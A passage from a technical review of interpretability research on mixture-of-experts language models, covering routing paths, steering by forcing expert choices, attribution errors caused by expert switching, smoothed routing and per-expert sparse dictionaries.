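The 99 percent figure is expected, because the visible part determines the scores. Ye and colleagues interpret the other figures to mean that the visible part is useful for only one layer, and that the experts then turn the blind part into the next layer's control signal.

The probes only partly support this account. With 32 to 128 equally used experts, a random guess would be right 1 to 3 percent of the time, so an accuracy of 35 percent means the visible part still carries a good deal of information about the next choice. The blind part predicts the current expert about as well as the next one, even though it cannot influence the current choice, so its accuracy for the next layer is weak evidence that it drives the choice there. The blind part also has many more dimensions, which gives its probes more inputs to predict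 from.

Ye and colleagues also report that the visible part "rotates", or changes considerably from one layer to the next. The blind part is much more stable, with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.90 between adjacent layers. But some of this contrast would appear even if the token's vector never changed, because each layer has its own router, which may read different directions. If two routers read perpendicular directions, the visible parts of the same vector have a similarity of 0, while the blind parts, which contain nearly everything else, remain almost identical.

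Labzin and colleagues tested how much of the change comes from the choice of coordinates. In four MoE models, they rotated each layer's visible part into a shared coordinate system and fitted one linear map, used for all layers, to predict each layer's visible part from the previous layer's. This map explained 39 to 71 percent of the variance, or 79 to 90 percent of what a separate map for each pair of layers explained. It did much worse without the alignment. So successive routing decisions are more closely related than the word "rotates" suggests.

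A second test by Labzin and colleagues supports Ye and colleagues' broader point. It compared the visible part with the same number of dimensions along which hidden states vary most. Those dimensions were easier to predict from layer to layer (81 percent of the variance in the shared-expert model, against 37 percent for the visible part), but they recovered only 40 to 80 percent of the selected experts in the four models, while the visible part recovered about 99 percent or more. Routing therefore depends on information that is less stable across layers than the most prominent directions of the hidden state.

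Ye and colleagues also found that routers give the most weight to the dimensions in which hidden states have the largest values. In OLMoE, a probe that used only the 40 largest of 2,048 dimensions predicted the top expert among 64 with about 50 percent accuracy, while 40 random dimensions gave 2 or 3 percent. They infer that each routing decision is coarse, so a model needs several layers to make fine distinctions. This inference is the basis for studying paths across layers instead of single layers.

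### Tokens that share a path

Ye and colleagues recorded the top-1 expert in layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, and grouped tokens with identical paths through those layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids. A third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. They also plotted the paths of 500 colons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the paths differed visibly depending on whether the colon came before a Python type, before a list, or between hours and minutes.

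They then tested whether the visible part is responsible for such groups. The full vector and the blind part have no expert choices, so the researchers used k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a set number of centers. They used 32 centers in each layer, to match the number of experts, and grouped tokens that had the same cluster assignments in all nine layers. They sampled 100 groups from each of the three versions and screened them automatically for interpretability. Ten tokens from a group that passed included, on average, 4.3 distinct tokens for the visible part, 1.4 for the full vector and 1.1 for the blind part.

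At least 95 percent of the groups from all three versions passed the screen. These results don't establish the abstract's claim that clusters in the visible part are "substantially more monosemantic" than those in the full representation, because ten copies of "cholesterol" are at least as easy to describe as ten different words for fats and sugars. The comparison does show that the visible part groups tokens more by meaning and less by spelling, which makes its groups more informative. Ye and colleagues didn't compare the visible part with other 32-dimensional parts of the vector, so the effect could come partly from the small number of dimensions.

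Ye and colleagues' other probes also indicate that routing in the middle layers depends little on surface features of the text. In those layers, information about language, token identity and position was mostly in the blind part. The visible part contained more of it in the first and last layers.

Routing across the whole model preserves much more detail. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained networks to identify tokens from the four experts selected in each of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers. The networks identified the exact token, out of a vocabulary of about 200,000, 63.1 percent of the time when given only that token's experts and 91.2 percent of the time when also given the experts of neighboring tokens. Whether paths group tokens by meaning therefore seems to depend on which layers the researcher includes and how many experts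 per layer.

### Whether a path adds anything

Nine layers of 32 experts allow $32^9$, or about 35 trillion, top-1 paths. Ten million tokens form about 50 trillion pairs, so if each token took a path uniformly at random, we would expect only one or two pairs to share a path. Ye and colleagues report thousands of coherent groups, which can't be chance.

However, a path might be easy to interpret only because it labels a small region of the space of hidden states. Wang and colleagues showed that similar hidden states use similar experts, so tokens whose experts match in nine successive layers may simply have very similar hidden states. Tokens with very similar hidden states tend to be related in dense models too.

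Longer paths define smaller regions, which makes them less useful as a catalog. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 24 layers of 16 experts and found 6.26 million different top-1 paths among 7.18 million tokens, so a list of paths would be almost as long as the text. They stress that tokens use only a small fraction of the roughly $10^{29}$ possible paths, which would be true of any sample of this size. The most common paths did have recognizable themes, such as punctuation, people's names and verbs like "said" and "explained".

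A token's expert in one layer also helps predict its expert in the next. Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so Gu and colleagues first matched each expert to the one in the next layer that received the most similar tokens. After matching, 62 percent of tokens went to the corresponding expert in the next layer, compared with about 6 percent for independent random choices among 16 experts. Each additional layer therefore adds less information about a token than it would if the choices were independent.

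A model may not need so many paths. Gu and colleagues trained a version in which neighboring layers share a router. After 1.25 percent of training, they identified the most frequent paths and allowed only those from then on. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 46.2 percent with 10 paths, 48.2 percent with 100 and 48.9 percent with 500, against 48.7 percent without the restriction. A person could examine 500 paths one by one, but each would handle 0.2 percent of all tokens on average, and Gu and colleagues didn't test whether every path had a coherent meaning.

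A path can't contain information that the hidden states lack, because the router computes its choices from them. It could still be a better summary of them than others of the same size. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) compared router scores with hidden states. They had a language model label each sentence or clause of Qwen3-30B-A3B's written reasoning with one of six roles, such as planning or checking earlier work, then trained probes to predict the label for single tokens. Probes using router scores from nine layers (1,152 numbers) reached an F1 of 0.659, compared with 0.658 for the best single layer's hidden state (2,048 numbers) and 0.657 for hidden states from the same nine layers compressed to 1,152 numbers.

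Routing was therefore as good a summary as the hidden state, but no better. The probes also used the scores of all 128 experts in each layer. An actual path includes only which experts ran, so it might be a worse summary.

Two comparisons would test paths more directly:

- For the analysis only, replace each router with a random matrix of the same size, and record which row gives the highest score in each layer. Group tokens by these random paths, using groups of the same size as the real ones. If the groups are equally coherent, the trained routers add nothing to the coherence.
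- Find two pairs of tokens whose hidden states are equally similar, where only one pair shares a path. If the model's later computations are reliably more alike for that pair, the path matters beyond the similarity of the hidden states.

### Forcing tokens onto a path

A token's path determines which parameters process it, so the path may affect the output even if it describes the token no better than the hidden state does. *What MoE Routing Controls* tests this by forcing tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B onto chosen paths.

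To build a path for religion, the researchers ran religious words through the model and took the expert that most often ranked first in each layer. During generation, they added a fixed bias to that expert's score in 16 middle layers, so that it replaced one of the eight experts that would otherwise have been selected. In the earlier toy layer, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, adding 3 to C's score would make C and A run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, instead of A and B.

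They did not directly change the hidden state entering each layer, the experts' parameters, the other scores or the selection rule. In the first steered layer, any change in the output must therefore come from the choice of experts and the weights given to their outputs. In later layers, the experts also receive different inputs, because the earlier changes have entered the residual stream. For comparison, they applied the same bias to a path of randomly chosen experts.

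The first test, on format, forced colons that introduce a Python type, as in "total: int", onto the path that colons take in clock times, now across 32 layers. Digits rose from 9 percent of the generated characters in the unmodified model to 79 percent, about a ninefold increase. The paper reports a 44-fold increase because it compares the result with a random path, which lowered digits to 2 percent. The output was mostly strings such as "188108824081", and none of the four published examples is a valid time.

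Paths for concepts had a weaker effect. The researchers built the religion path from Chinese words and measured how it changed the probability of English religious words after 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". The two sets of words share no tokens, so the model could not raise this probability by repeating the words that defined the path. The probability of a religious word rose from about 0.12 to 0.83 percent, roughly seven times the level for a random path. A money path raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the random level, but their share of the generated text stayed near 1 percent.

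The researchers suggest that a format reinforces itself because each digit in the text makes further digits more likely. In support, steering only the first four of 12 generated tokens raised the share of digits to 60 percent. A simpler explanation for much of the difference between formats and concepts could be that the format path raises probabilities more. Steering toward clock times raised the probability of clock-time tokens above 40 percent, whereas religious words had a probability of only 0.83 percent per token, so a 20-token passage would contain one only about 15 percent of the time. Separating the two explanations would require a concept path that raises probabilities as much as the format path does.

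Only two of nine concepts, religion and money, responded strongly, while law responded weakly. Forcing tokens onto the path for nature raised the probability of religious words and lowered that of nature words. Forcing tokens onto the path that a concept's words usually take therefore does not always make the model more likely to use those words.

Besides selecting the target expert, the bias raised its weight to about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for an expert the router ranks first without interference. The researchers therefore repeated the religion test with weights set directly. At a weight of 0.42, the religion experts still raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times its normal level, while random experts did not raise it. The result for a second list of religious words was not statistically reliable, and the effect disappeared at a weight of 0.125. So it matters which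 experts run, but the largest effects depend on unusually high weights.

These results do not show that the sequence has an effect beyond the combined effects of its individual experts. If every expert on the religion path slightly raises the probability of religious words, promoting 16 of them will have a larger effect than promoting one, regardless of the path they form. The researchers could test this by steering each layer separately and comparing the sum of the effects with the effect of steering all the layers at once. When they removed single target experts that the router had selected without steering, they found no reliable effect specific to the concept, but they did not remove whole paths. The results for religion also varied widely in other models, from 3.2 times the random level in Qwen1.5-MoE to 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

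Sets of experts can affect generated text without forming a path. In *Routes of Reasoning*, suppressing 200 experts associated with planning shortened Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers to 100 mathematics problems by 22 percent. Suppressing experts associated with checking earlier work made the answers 5 percent longer, although one would expect less checking to shorten them. The paper's explanation is that each new round of checking begins with a plan, such as "Let me check again". Across four models and four benchmarks, suppressing the selected sets shortened the output by a median of 30 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, while suppressing random sets of the same size usually lengthened it. This is good evidence that routing can control behavior, but researchers who relied on the labels alone would have suppressed the wrong experts.

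### Learned routing between layers

Some models also route between layers, giving each layer a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs instead of adding them up equally. Anyone can record these weights, which might show how information moves through the model. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether they do, using two models with 0.6 billion parameters.

The first had learned with ordinary equal sums, and Javadov only afterwards loaded it into software that uses weighted mixtures. With $S$ sources to choose from, the software gave the current state a weight of

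$$\frac{e^3}{S - 1 + e^3}$$

and divided the rest equally. That is 0.95 with two sources and 0.74 with eight. The average over the model is 0.84, which is also what Javadov measured. These weights looked like routing but were the same for every text. The second model had learned its weights during training.

Javadov gave both models 200 small memory problems, such as recalling which color belonged to which name. To test each type of source, Javadov set its weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. In the first model, only the current state mattered. The second model had three separate pathways. Early feed-forward layers relied on the token's original embedding (its vector before the first layer), early attention and feed-forward layers relied on the current state, and late attention layers relied on much older states.

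Even in the second model, a source with more weight could have less effect. In the feed-forward layers, the current state had 60 percent of the weight and the embedding had 23 percent, but removing the embedding lowered the log-probability by 6.4, while removing the current state lowered it by only 1.3. Another source had about 9 percent of the weight and almost no effect. The three pathways may not be typical, because Javadov tested only one model of each kind on one artificial task. Both models got just over half of the four-choice problems right, which is another reason for caution.

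Top-1 expert paths have a similar weakness because they record only the expert with the largest weight in each layer. Zhuo and colleagues found that this weight averaged 0.23 in one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, so a top-1 path there leaves out seven experts that together hold an average of 77 percent of the weight.

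## Why causes are harder to trace when experts switch

Researchers can find out what an expert contributes to an answer by changing its output and running the model again. Testing many experts this way takes a long time, so they often estimate the effects from gradients instead. These estimates are reliable only if the rest of the model responds smoothly to the change. An MoE model may not, because a small change in one layer can make a later router select a different expert.

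### Measuring an effect and estimating it

The standard measurement is activation patching, which overwrites an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with factual recall:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a feed-forward layer, with the saved one.
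3. See how far the logits move from "Rome" toward "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other component of interest.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the method finds components that deal with the landmark and leaves out those that deal with English or with locations in general. In an MoE model, an expert may run on the second prompt but not on the first, which leaves no saved activation to copy. Researchers then have to patch the whole layer's output or force the expert to run.

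The fourth step needs one run per component. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a single backward pass, the computation that produces gradients. If $M(a)$ is the answer score as a function of an activation $a$, and $\delta$ is the change to that activation, the true effect and its estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in dense models comes from the response of later layers, not from the component that changes. They therefore add a second-order term, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. For large changes, they split $\delta$ into $K$ steps and recompute the derivatives at each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, five steps reduced the error for the most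 important attention heads from 19.8 to 3.5 percent. If the response is smooth enough, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

### A jump that gradients miss

Suppose a layer runs only the expert with the highest routing score, and expert B leads expert C by 0.50 to 0.48. B adds 1 to the answer score, and C would subtract 1. An edit in an earlier layer raises C's routing score by 0.03 and has no other direct effect. C now leads by 0.51 to 0.50 and replaces B, so the answer score falls by 2.

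The gradient-based estimate of the change is zero, because a tiny increase in C's score leaves B selected with a weight of 1. The second derivative is also zero. Splitting the edit into five steps would mean taking the derivative with C's score at 0.480, 0.486, 0.492, 0.498 and 0.504, but it is zero at all five, even at 0.504, where C is already selected.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, give the general rule. Let $f(t)$ be the answer score as an edit grows from nothing ($t = 0$) to its full size ($t = 1$), and let the selected experts change at the points $\tau_j$. Then

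$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \big[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\big].$$

Using more steps improves the estimate of the integral but never adds the jumps to the sum. In the example, the integral is 0 and the only jump is −2.

Most real jumps are probably much smaller. When two experts tie for the last of $k$ places, whichever is chosen gets the same weight $g$, so swapping them changes the layer's output by $g\,(E_C(x) - E_B(x))$. Because $g$ is the smallest of $k$ weights that sum to 1, it is at most 0.125 with eight active experts. The jump is even smaller if the two experts have similar outputs.

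The scores that determine which experts are selected are often close, however. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured the gap between the last selected expert's score and the next one in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The median gap was between 0.047 and 0.078, and 62 to 79 percent of the gaps were below 0.1. Compressing the models to 4 bits per weight changed 40 to 57 percent of the selected sets of experts. But routing changes accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the changes in the model's top predicted token, so frequent switching need not have large effects.

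Edits outside the experts can also affect routing. In a Qwen MoE model, suppressing one attention head reduced the average routing probability of the top four experts by 54 percent, according to *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025).

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found signs of the problem in OLMoE with a related method, integrated gradients. The method adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and the contributions it assigns to the input tokens should sum to the total change in the score. Over 60 questions, the median gap between that sum and the actual change was 56 percent of the change with 20 steps along the path, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200. When Nguyen fixed the selected experts and let only their weights vary, the gap fell steadily from 37 percent with 50 steps to 17 percent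 with 200.

Switching therefore caused much, but not all, of the discrepancy. The attributions were still useful for ranking input tokens. When Nguyen removed the tokens in order of attributed importance, this ranking did better than random orderings for 91 percent of the predicted tokens.

### Predicting what a replacement will do

Xu and colleagues replaced experts in Gemma 4 26B-A4B and in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts per layer, using 158 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. At the last token of the prompt, they replaced one of the eight active experts (the strongest, a middle-ranked one or the weakest) with one of the 16 highest-scoring inactive experts. They did this in one, two or three chosen layers, and the other layers selected their experts normally.

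Each estimate is of the change in the logit gap between the reference answer and its strongest competitor. The table gives the average absolute error over 13 replacements per question. The last column is for a second-order estimate with a correction for expert switches.

| Model | Benchmark | Predicting no change | First-order | Second-order, five steps | Corrected for switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
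| Qwen3.6 | MMLU-Pro | 0.1223 | 0.0676 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 |
| Qwen3.6 | SuperGPQA | 0.0990 | 0.0557 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 |
| Qwen3.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0768 | 0.0357 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 |
| Gemma 4 | MMLU-Pro | 0.3001 | 0.1478 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 |
| Gemma 4 | SuperGPQA | 0.2264 | 0.0975 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 |
| Gemma 4 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.2757 | 0.1031 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 |

Compared with the five-step method, the correction reduced the error by 60 to 63 percent on Qwen and by 22 to 47 percent on Gemma. The smallest reduction, for Gemma on Humanity's Last Exam, is also the least certain. The five-step method, which uses gradients alone, already had about half the error of predicting no change on Qwen and 62 to 76 percent less error on Gemma.

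Better predictions also helped identify the most influential edits. For 24 of the questions, each method had to pick the five most influential of 32 combinations of two or three replacements. A random choice would find 16 percent of the true top five. The five-step method found 63 percent on Qwen and 78 percent on Gemma. The corrected method found 79 percent on Qwen and 83 percent on Gemma, though the gain on Gemma was about as large as its standard error.

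Xu and colleagues also measured each replacement separately and added up the effects. They found only 69 and 77 percent this way, so even exact measurements of single experts don't fully predict the effects of combinations.

### Fixing the later experts

To test whether switching causes the errors, Xu and colleagues ran the 32 combinations again in the actual models but forced the later layers to keep their original experts. The experts' weights and all other computation could still change. The five-step method's error fell from 0.0553 to 0.00025 on Qwen and from 0.1215 to 0.0014 on Gemma, and it fell on every question. The average size of the effects was still 91 percent of its normal value on Qwen and 93 percent on Gemma.

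The 9 percent figure for Qwen understates how much switching contributes to the effect, because switches make some effects larger and others smaller, and these changes mostly cancel out in the average size. For individual combinations, fixing the experts changed the effect by 0.0583 on average, more than half of the average effect of 0.1078.

That figure is close to the five-step method's error of 0.0553. On Gemma the two figures are 0.1233 and 0.1215. The method therefore seems to estimate almost exactly what a replacement would do if no later expert switched, so its error roughly equals the effect of switching. At least one later layer switched experts in 92 percent of the combinations on Qwen and 84 percent on Gemma.

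Taking twenty smaller steps instead of five barely reduced the error, as the formula for jumps predicts. On a subset of the combinations, the error fell from 0.05692 to 0.05691 on Qwen and from 0.1152 to 0.1134 on Gemma.

### A correction that follows the switches

The correction estimates which later experts will change and what difference that will make. It works as follows:

1. Run the unmodified model once. Record every router's scores and the outputs of the candidate experts, including those that were not selected. Compute derivatives that link each expert's output to the scores in later routers and to the answer gap.
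2. Make the replacement in the first edited layer and calculate how the expert weights change.
3. Use the derivatives to predict how this shifts the scores in the next router.
4. Apply the model's own selection rule to the shifted scores. If a different expert gets in, include the consequences in the shifts for all later routers.
5. Continue through the layers and add up the estimated effects on the answer gap. Call the total $S_{\text{nat}}$.
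6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the later experts fixed and call that total $S_{\text{fix}}$.
7. Add the difference to a one-step second-order estimate:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \hat{\Delta}_{\text{second-order}} + S_{\text{nat}} - S_{\text{fix}}.$$

At each router, the calculation includes only the part of the weight change that a derivative leaves out,

$$r = g(z + d) - g(z) - L\,d,$$

where $z$ is the vector of original scores, $d$ the predicted shift, $g$ the rule that turns scores into weights, and $L$ the derivative of that rule. In the example with B and C, the weights change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and $L$ is zero, so $r = (-1, 1)$. B is worth 1 and C is worth −1, which gives $S_{\text{nat}} = -1 - 1 = -2$. With the experts fixed, $r$ is zero and so is $S_{\text{fix}}$. The second-order estimate is zero too, so the method correctly predicts a fall of 2.

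The method never uses measured effects, so it can't have learned the answers from them. But it assumes that each expert's output stays the same as on the original input, and this assumption becomes less accurate as edits get larger.

The correction's main drawback is that it is slow. For 32 combinations on one question, the preparation and second-order estimates took about 112 seconds on Qwen, while running the edited model directly took 2.3 seconds. For now, the correction is more useful for explaining why gradients fail than for saving time.

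The gains may also depend on numerical precision. The main results use 32-bit arithmetic. In earlier 16-bit runs on the MMLU-Pro questions, the correction reduced the error by only 6 percent on Qwen and 14 percent on Gemma. All the edits were in three layers at the last prompt token, and the measured outcome was the next token's logits, so the results may not extend to edits at earlier tokens or to effects on long answers.

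### Where the boundaries lie

*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies the points where the selected experts change. A router with linear scores divides its input space into regions, each with one set of active experts. The simplest boundary between regions is a tie between one active and one inactive expert. In the paper's terminology, this tie has order 1, and a tie among $n + 1$ experts at the cutoff has order $n$.

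Exact ties take up no volume, but the regions near them do. Within a ball of radius $R$, the share of the volume within a distance $\epsilon$ of an order-$n$ boundary is roughly proportional to $(\epsilon/R)^n$ when $R$ is large. If $\epsilon/R$ is 0.01, each additional expert in the tie multiplies the share by 0.01 times a constant. These constants grow with the number of experts and dimensions, so real models may be far from the large-$R$ limit.

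Tran Huu and colleagues also consider an input that drifts at random. They prove that it eventually crosses a boundary, and that with probability 1 the first crossing is a tie between just two experts. The probability of a crossing by time $t$ is at least

$$2\big(1 - \Phi(r/\sqrt{t})\big),$$

where $r$ is the distance to the nearest boundary relative to the strength of the drift and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By the time the typical drift is as large as that distance, a switch has happened with a probability of at least 32 percent.

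This supports treating a switch as one expert replacing another when tracing causes. But an edit to a model is not random drift, and it affects many layers at once. In Xu and colleagues' combinations on Qwen, an average of 3.2 later layers changed experts. The theory also treats every part of the ball alike, but real hidden states occupy only some of it. Felicio's measured gaps are therefore a better guide to how often hidden states are near a tie.

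### Smoother routing and its costs

One way to remove the jumps is to also run experts that score just below the cutoff. SmoothSMoE, proposed by Tran Huu and colleagues, runs those scoring within $\epsilon$ of the last selected expert and gives them weights that fall to zero at the edge of that margin.

In the same example, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and the simplest version of their smoothing function, B and C have weights of 0.63 and 0.37 before the edit, for an answer score of 0.26. After the edit, the weights are 0.44 and 0.56 and the score is −0.12, a fall of 0.38 instead of 2. A gradient predicts a fall of 0.48, which is about a quarter too large but much closer than a prediction of zero.

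The method adjusts $\epsilon$ so that each token uses half an extra expert on average, which adds 25 percent to expert computation when two experts are normally active and 6 percent when eight are. In a small language model with two of 16 experts active, test perplexity fell from 35.5 to 34.4.

The finished model doesn't need smoothing to keep most of this benefit. When Tran Huu and colleagues phased the smoothing out during training, perplexity was 34.6 with ordinary hard routing. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also smooths the cutoff only during training, as does DenseMixer, a method that *ProbMoE* (2026) describes. Developers who care only about performance therefore have little reason to keep the smoothing, and without it the jumps come back.

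Continuity alone doesn't make gradients accurate. With a margin of $\epsilon = 0.001$, the transition from B to C would happen while C's score rose from 0.499 to 0.501, and the five-step method would skip it. The margin has to be wide compared with the shifts that edits cause, and a wider margin means running more experts. Tran Huu and colleagues tested continuity and performance but not attribution.

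Other continuous designs also have drawbacks. Tran Huu and colleagues note that routers based on ReLU need an initial training phase that takes nearly as much compute as training a dense model, and that mixing tokens across experts doesn't suit models that generate text from left to right. *SoftMoE* (2026) instead replaces top-$k$ selection with a differentiable approximation.

Another option is to change the function that turns scores into weights. Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026), in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, trained models with 1 billion parameters that differ only in this function. Softmax gives every expert a positive probability. Sparsemax computes $p_j = \max(z_j - \tau, 0)$, with $\tau$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1, so low-scoring experts get exactly zero. The models selected two experts during training. When they were then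 run with eight, the loss rose by 0.58 nats with softmax but by only 0.02 with sparsemax, which gave most of the extra experts no weight and used 4.3 experts on average. For two other functions that can output zeros, the increase was between these values.

This matters for tracing because an expert whose weight starts from zero causes no jump. Sparsemax limited to two experts still has jumps, because more than two experts had positive probabilities in 79 percent of cases and the cutoff removed the rest. With a limit of eight, the cutoff should rarely remove any, so jumps should become rare, though with about twice as many active experts. Brogueira and colleagues did not test this. None of the alternatives to softmax improved validation loss, though the differences were only about 0.01 and each came from a single training run.

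### When to run the model instead

Direct intervention is the better choice when the number of candidates is manageable, as it often is. At the speed Xu and colleagues report, 10,000 edits to Qwen would take about 12 minutes per question. Testing all of the nearly 118,000 possible combinations in their three layers would take about two and a half hours. The five-step method would take more than nine days because it computes derivatives separately for each combination.

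First-order estimates remain useful for drawing up a shortlist of components because one backward pass covers them all. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) reports that such estimates had rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.78 with measured effects in two ordinary MoE models. The shortlist should be generous, though, since a component that acts mainly through a switch may get an estimate near zero. Zhang and Wang use second derivatives to flag unreliable estimates, but these derivatives can be small right up to a switch. A better warning sign would be a predicted shift in router scores that is larger than the gap at the cutoff.

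As a compromise, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes measuring a few components exactly and using the errors in their estimates to correct the others. The method relies on each component's error being similar across prompts for the same task. This may be less true in MoE models, where an expert switch depends on how close the router's scores are for each token.

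Claims about what will happen when someone removes or replaces an expert need a direct test. So do attribution graphs built from MoE neurons, because they estimate influence rather than measure it. Experiments that force tokens onto chosen paths already measure influence directly. It helps to run each edit twice, once with free routing and once with the later experts fixed. The free run measures what the edited model would do, and the difference between the two runs measures how much of that depends on switching.

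Even direct runs need a check for noise, because rounding alone can change a routing decision when experts' scores are close. In *MoE Pretraining* (2026), changing only how the computation was divided among processors altered some routing decisions within the first 16 training steps. The median score gap for these decisions was 380 to 700 times smaller than for the others. Researchers should use the same precision and hardware setup for both runs, and repeat the unedited run to see how much its output varies.

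## Feature dictionaries that use routing

Most of the experiments so far have dealt with whole experts or single neurons. To work with features, researchers need a sparse dictionary, such as an SAE or a transcoder. An MoE layer has more places to attach one than a dense layer, because each expert produces its own output before the layer adds the outputs together.

### Four places to attach a dictionary

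Researchers most often train SAEs on the residual stream. An SAE there covers everything that attention and all earlier layers have written, but it can't show which expert wrote a feature, or whether any expert did.

A second option is to train the dictionary on the layer's summed output, as Zhuo and colleagues did. They could split each feature's activation among the experts afterwards, but the dictionary learns only from the sum. If one expert adds (1, 0) and another adds (−1, 0), the sum is zero, the same as if neither expert had added anything.

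A dictionary trained on the experts' separate outputs captures what each expert contributes. In a model with eight active experts, it has to process eight vectors per token instead of one. It still doesn't show what in the input led an expert to produce its output.

A transcoder is trained to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can show how one depends on the other. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) argues for this approach because a link between sparse autoencoder (SAE) features before and after a layer may hold for the text under study but fail on other text. In an MoE model, a transcoder for the whole layer also has to reproduce the router's behavior, including its abrupt switches, which a transcoder for a single expert doesn't have to do.

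### Dictionaries released for large MoE models

Developers have released several dictionaries for large MoE models, and the ones described here ignore the division into experts. In 2025, Goodfire trained two SAEs on the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes features for behaviors such as backtracking and uses them for steering, or strengthening a feature while the model writes. Strengthening a "division" feature changed the model's answer to "What is 1024 times 2?"

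For some features, steering more strongly made R1 return to its original behavior before its output became incoherent. Goodfire's working hypothesis is that the model recognizes its own confusion and corrects course. A large change to the residual stream is also likely to change which experts run in later layers, so recording the routing during steering would be a useful check.

Andy Arditi's SAEs for gpt-oss-20b followed in September 2025. They describe the residual stream with about 131,000 features, according to the *gpt-oss-20b* page on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing dictionaries. The largest set is the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven models. Two of them are MoE models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each has a dictionary of about 32,000 features and one of about 128,000 for its 2,048-dimensional residual stream. The Qwen Team made the wider version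 only for the MoE models, to capture finer distinctions.

One reason for using the stream may be that it takes less storage. In *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire reports collecting activations from one layer of the MoE model Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens for a first look at the model. These activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Storing the outputs of eight experts separately would take roughly eight times as much space.

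Researchers can still use dictionaries that ignore experts to compare an MoE model with a dense one. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* trains a crosscoder, a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of two models from one set of feature activations, with separate output directions for each model. Both models were five-layer transformers with the same number of active parameters. The crosscoder explained about 87 percent of the variance in their third-layer outputs. It found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 almost exclusive to the dense model, and 910 almost exclusive to the MoE model.

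The paper concludes that the MoE model has fewer but more specialized features. The evidence that they are more specialized is weak, since the MoE-only features were active more often than the shared ones. The count of shared features is also doubtful, because the crosscoder classified features by how strongly each model used them, and some features it classified as shared pointed in opposite directions in the two models.

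### One small dictionary for each expert

Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, tested whether a dictionary improves when it follows the model's own routing. Their method, NR-SAE, gives every routed expert a bank of 512 features. They applied it to the 15th of 30 layers in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 128 routed experts, so the dictionary has 65,536 features in total. For each token, it works as follows:

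1. The model's router selects eight experts, as usual. Training the dictionary doesn't change the router.
2. Only the eight matching banks open, which leaves 4,096 candidate features.
3. Each open bank keeps its four most active features, for a total of at most 32.
4. Each bank uses its four features to reconstruct the output of its own expert.

Leaving out a constant shift, the bank of expert $i$ computes

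$$\hat{y}_i = D_i\,\text{TopK}_4\big(\text{ReLU}(E_i u + b_i)\big).$$

In the SAE version, $u$ is the expert's output $y_i$. In the transcoder version, $u$ is the input that all the experts receive. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum \|g_i\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\|^2}{\sum \|g_i\,(y_i - \bar{y})\|^2},$$

where both sums run over all tokens and their selected experts, $g_i$ is the routing weight, and $\bar{y}$ is the average expert output. The loss is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that always predicts the average. Because the weights are squared, an error in an expert with weight 0.4 counts 16 times as much as an equal error in one with weight 0.1. The reported score, variance explained, is 1 minus this ratio on a fixed set of 250,000 tokens.

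NR-SAE could do well simply because it stores many features or because it chooses from a short list. Bistras and Johnson therefore compared it with three controls that also keep up to 32 features per token:

- **Wide rank banks** store as many features as NR-SAE, but assign banks by routing rank. The highest-ranked expert always uses the first bank, whichever expert it is. This tests whether a large store of features is enough.
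- **Narrow rank banks** work the same way but offer only as many candidates per token as NR-SAE. This tests whether a short list is enough.
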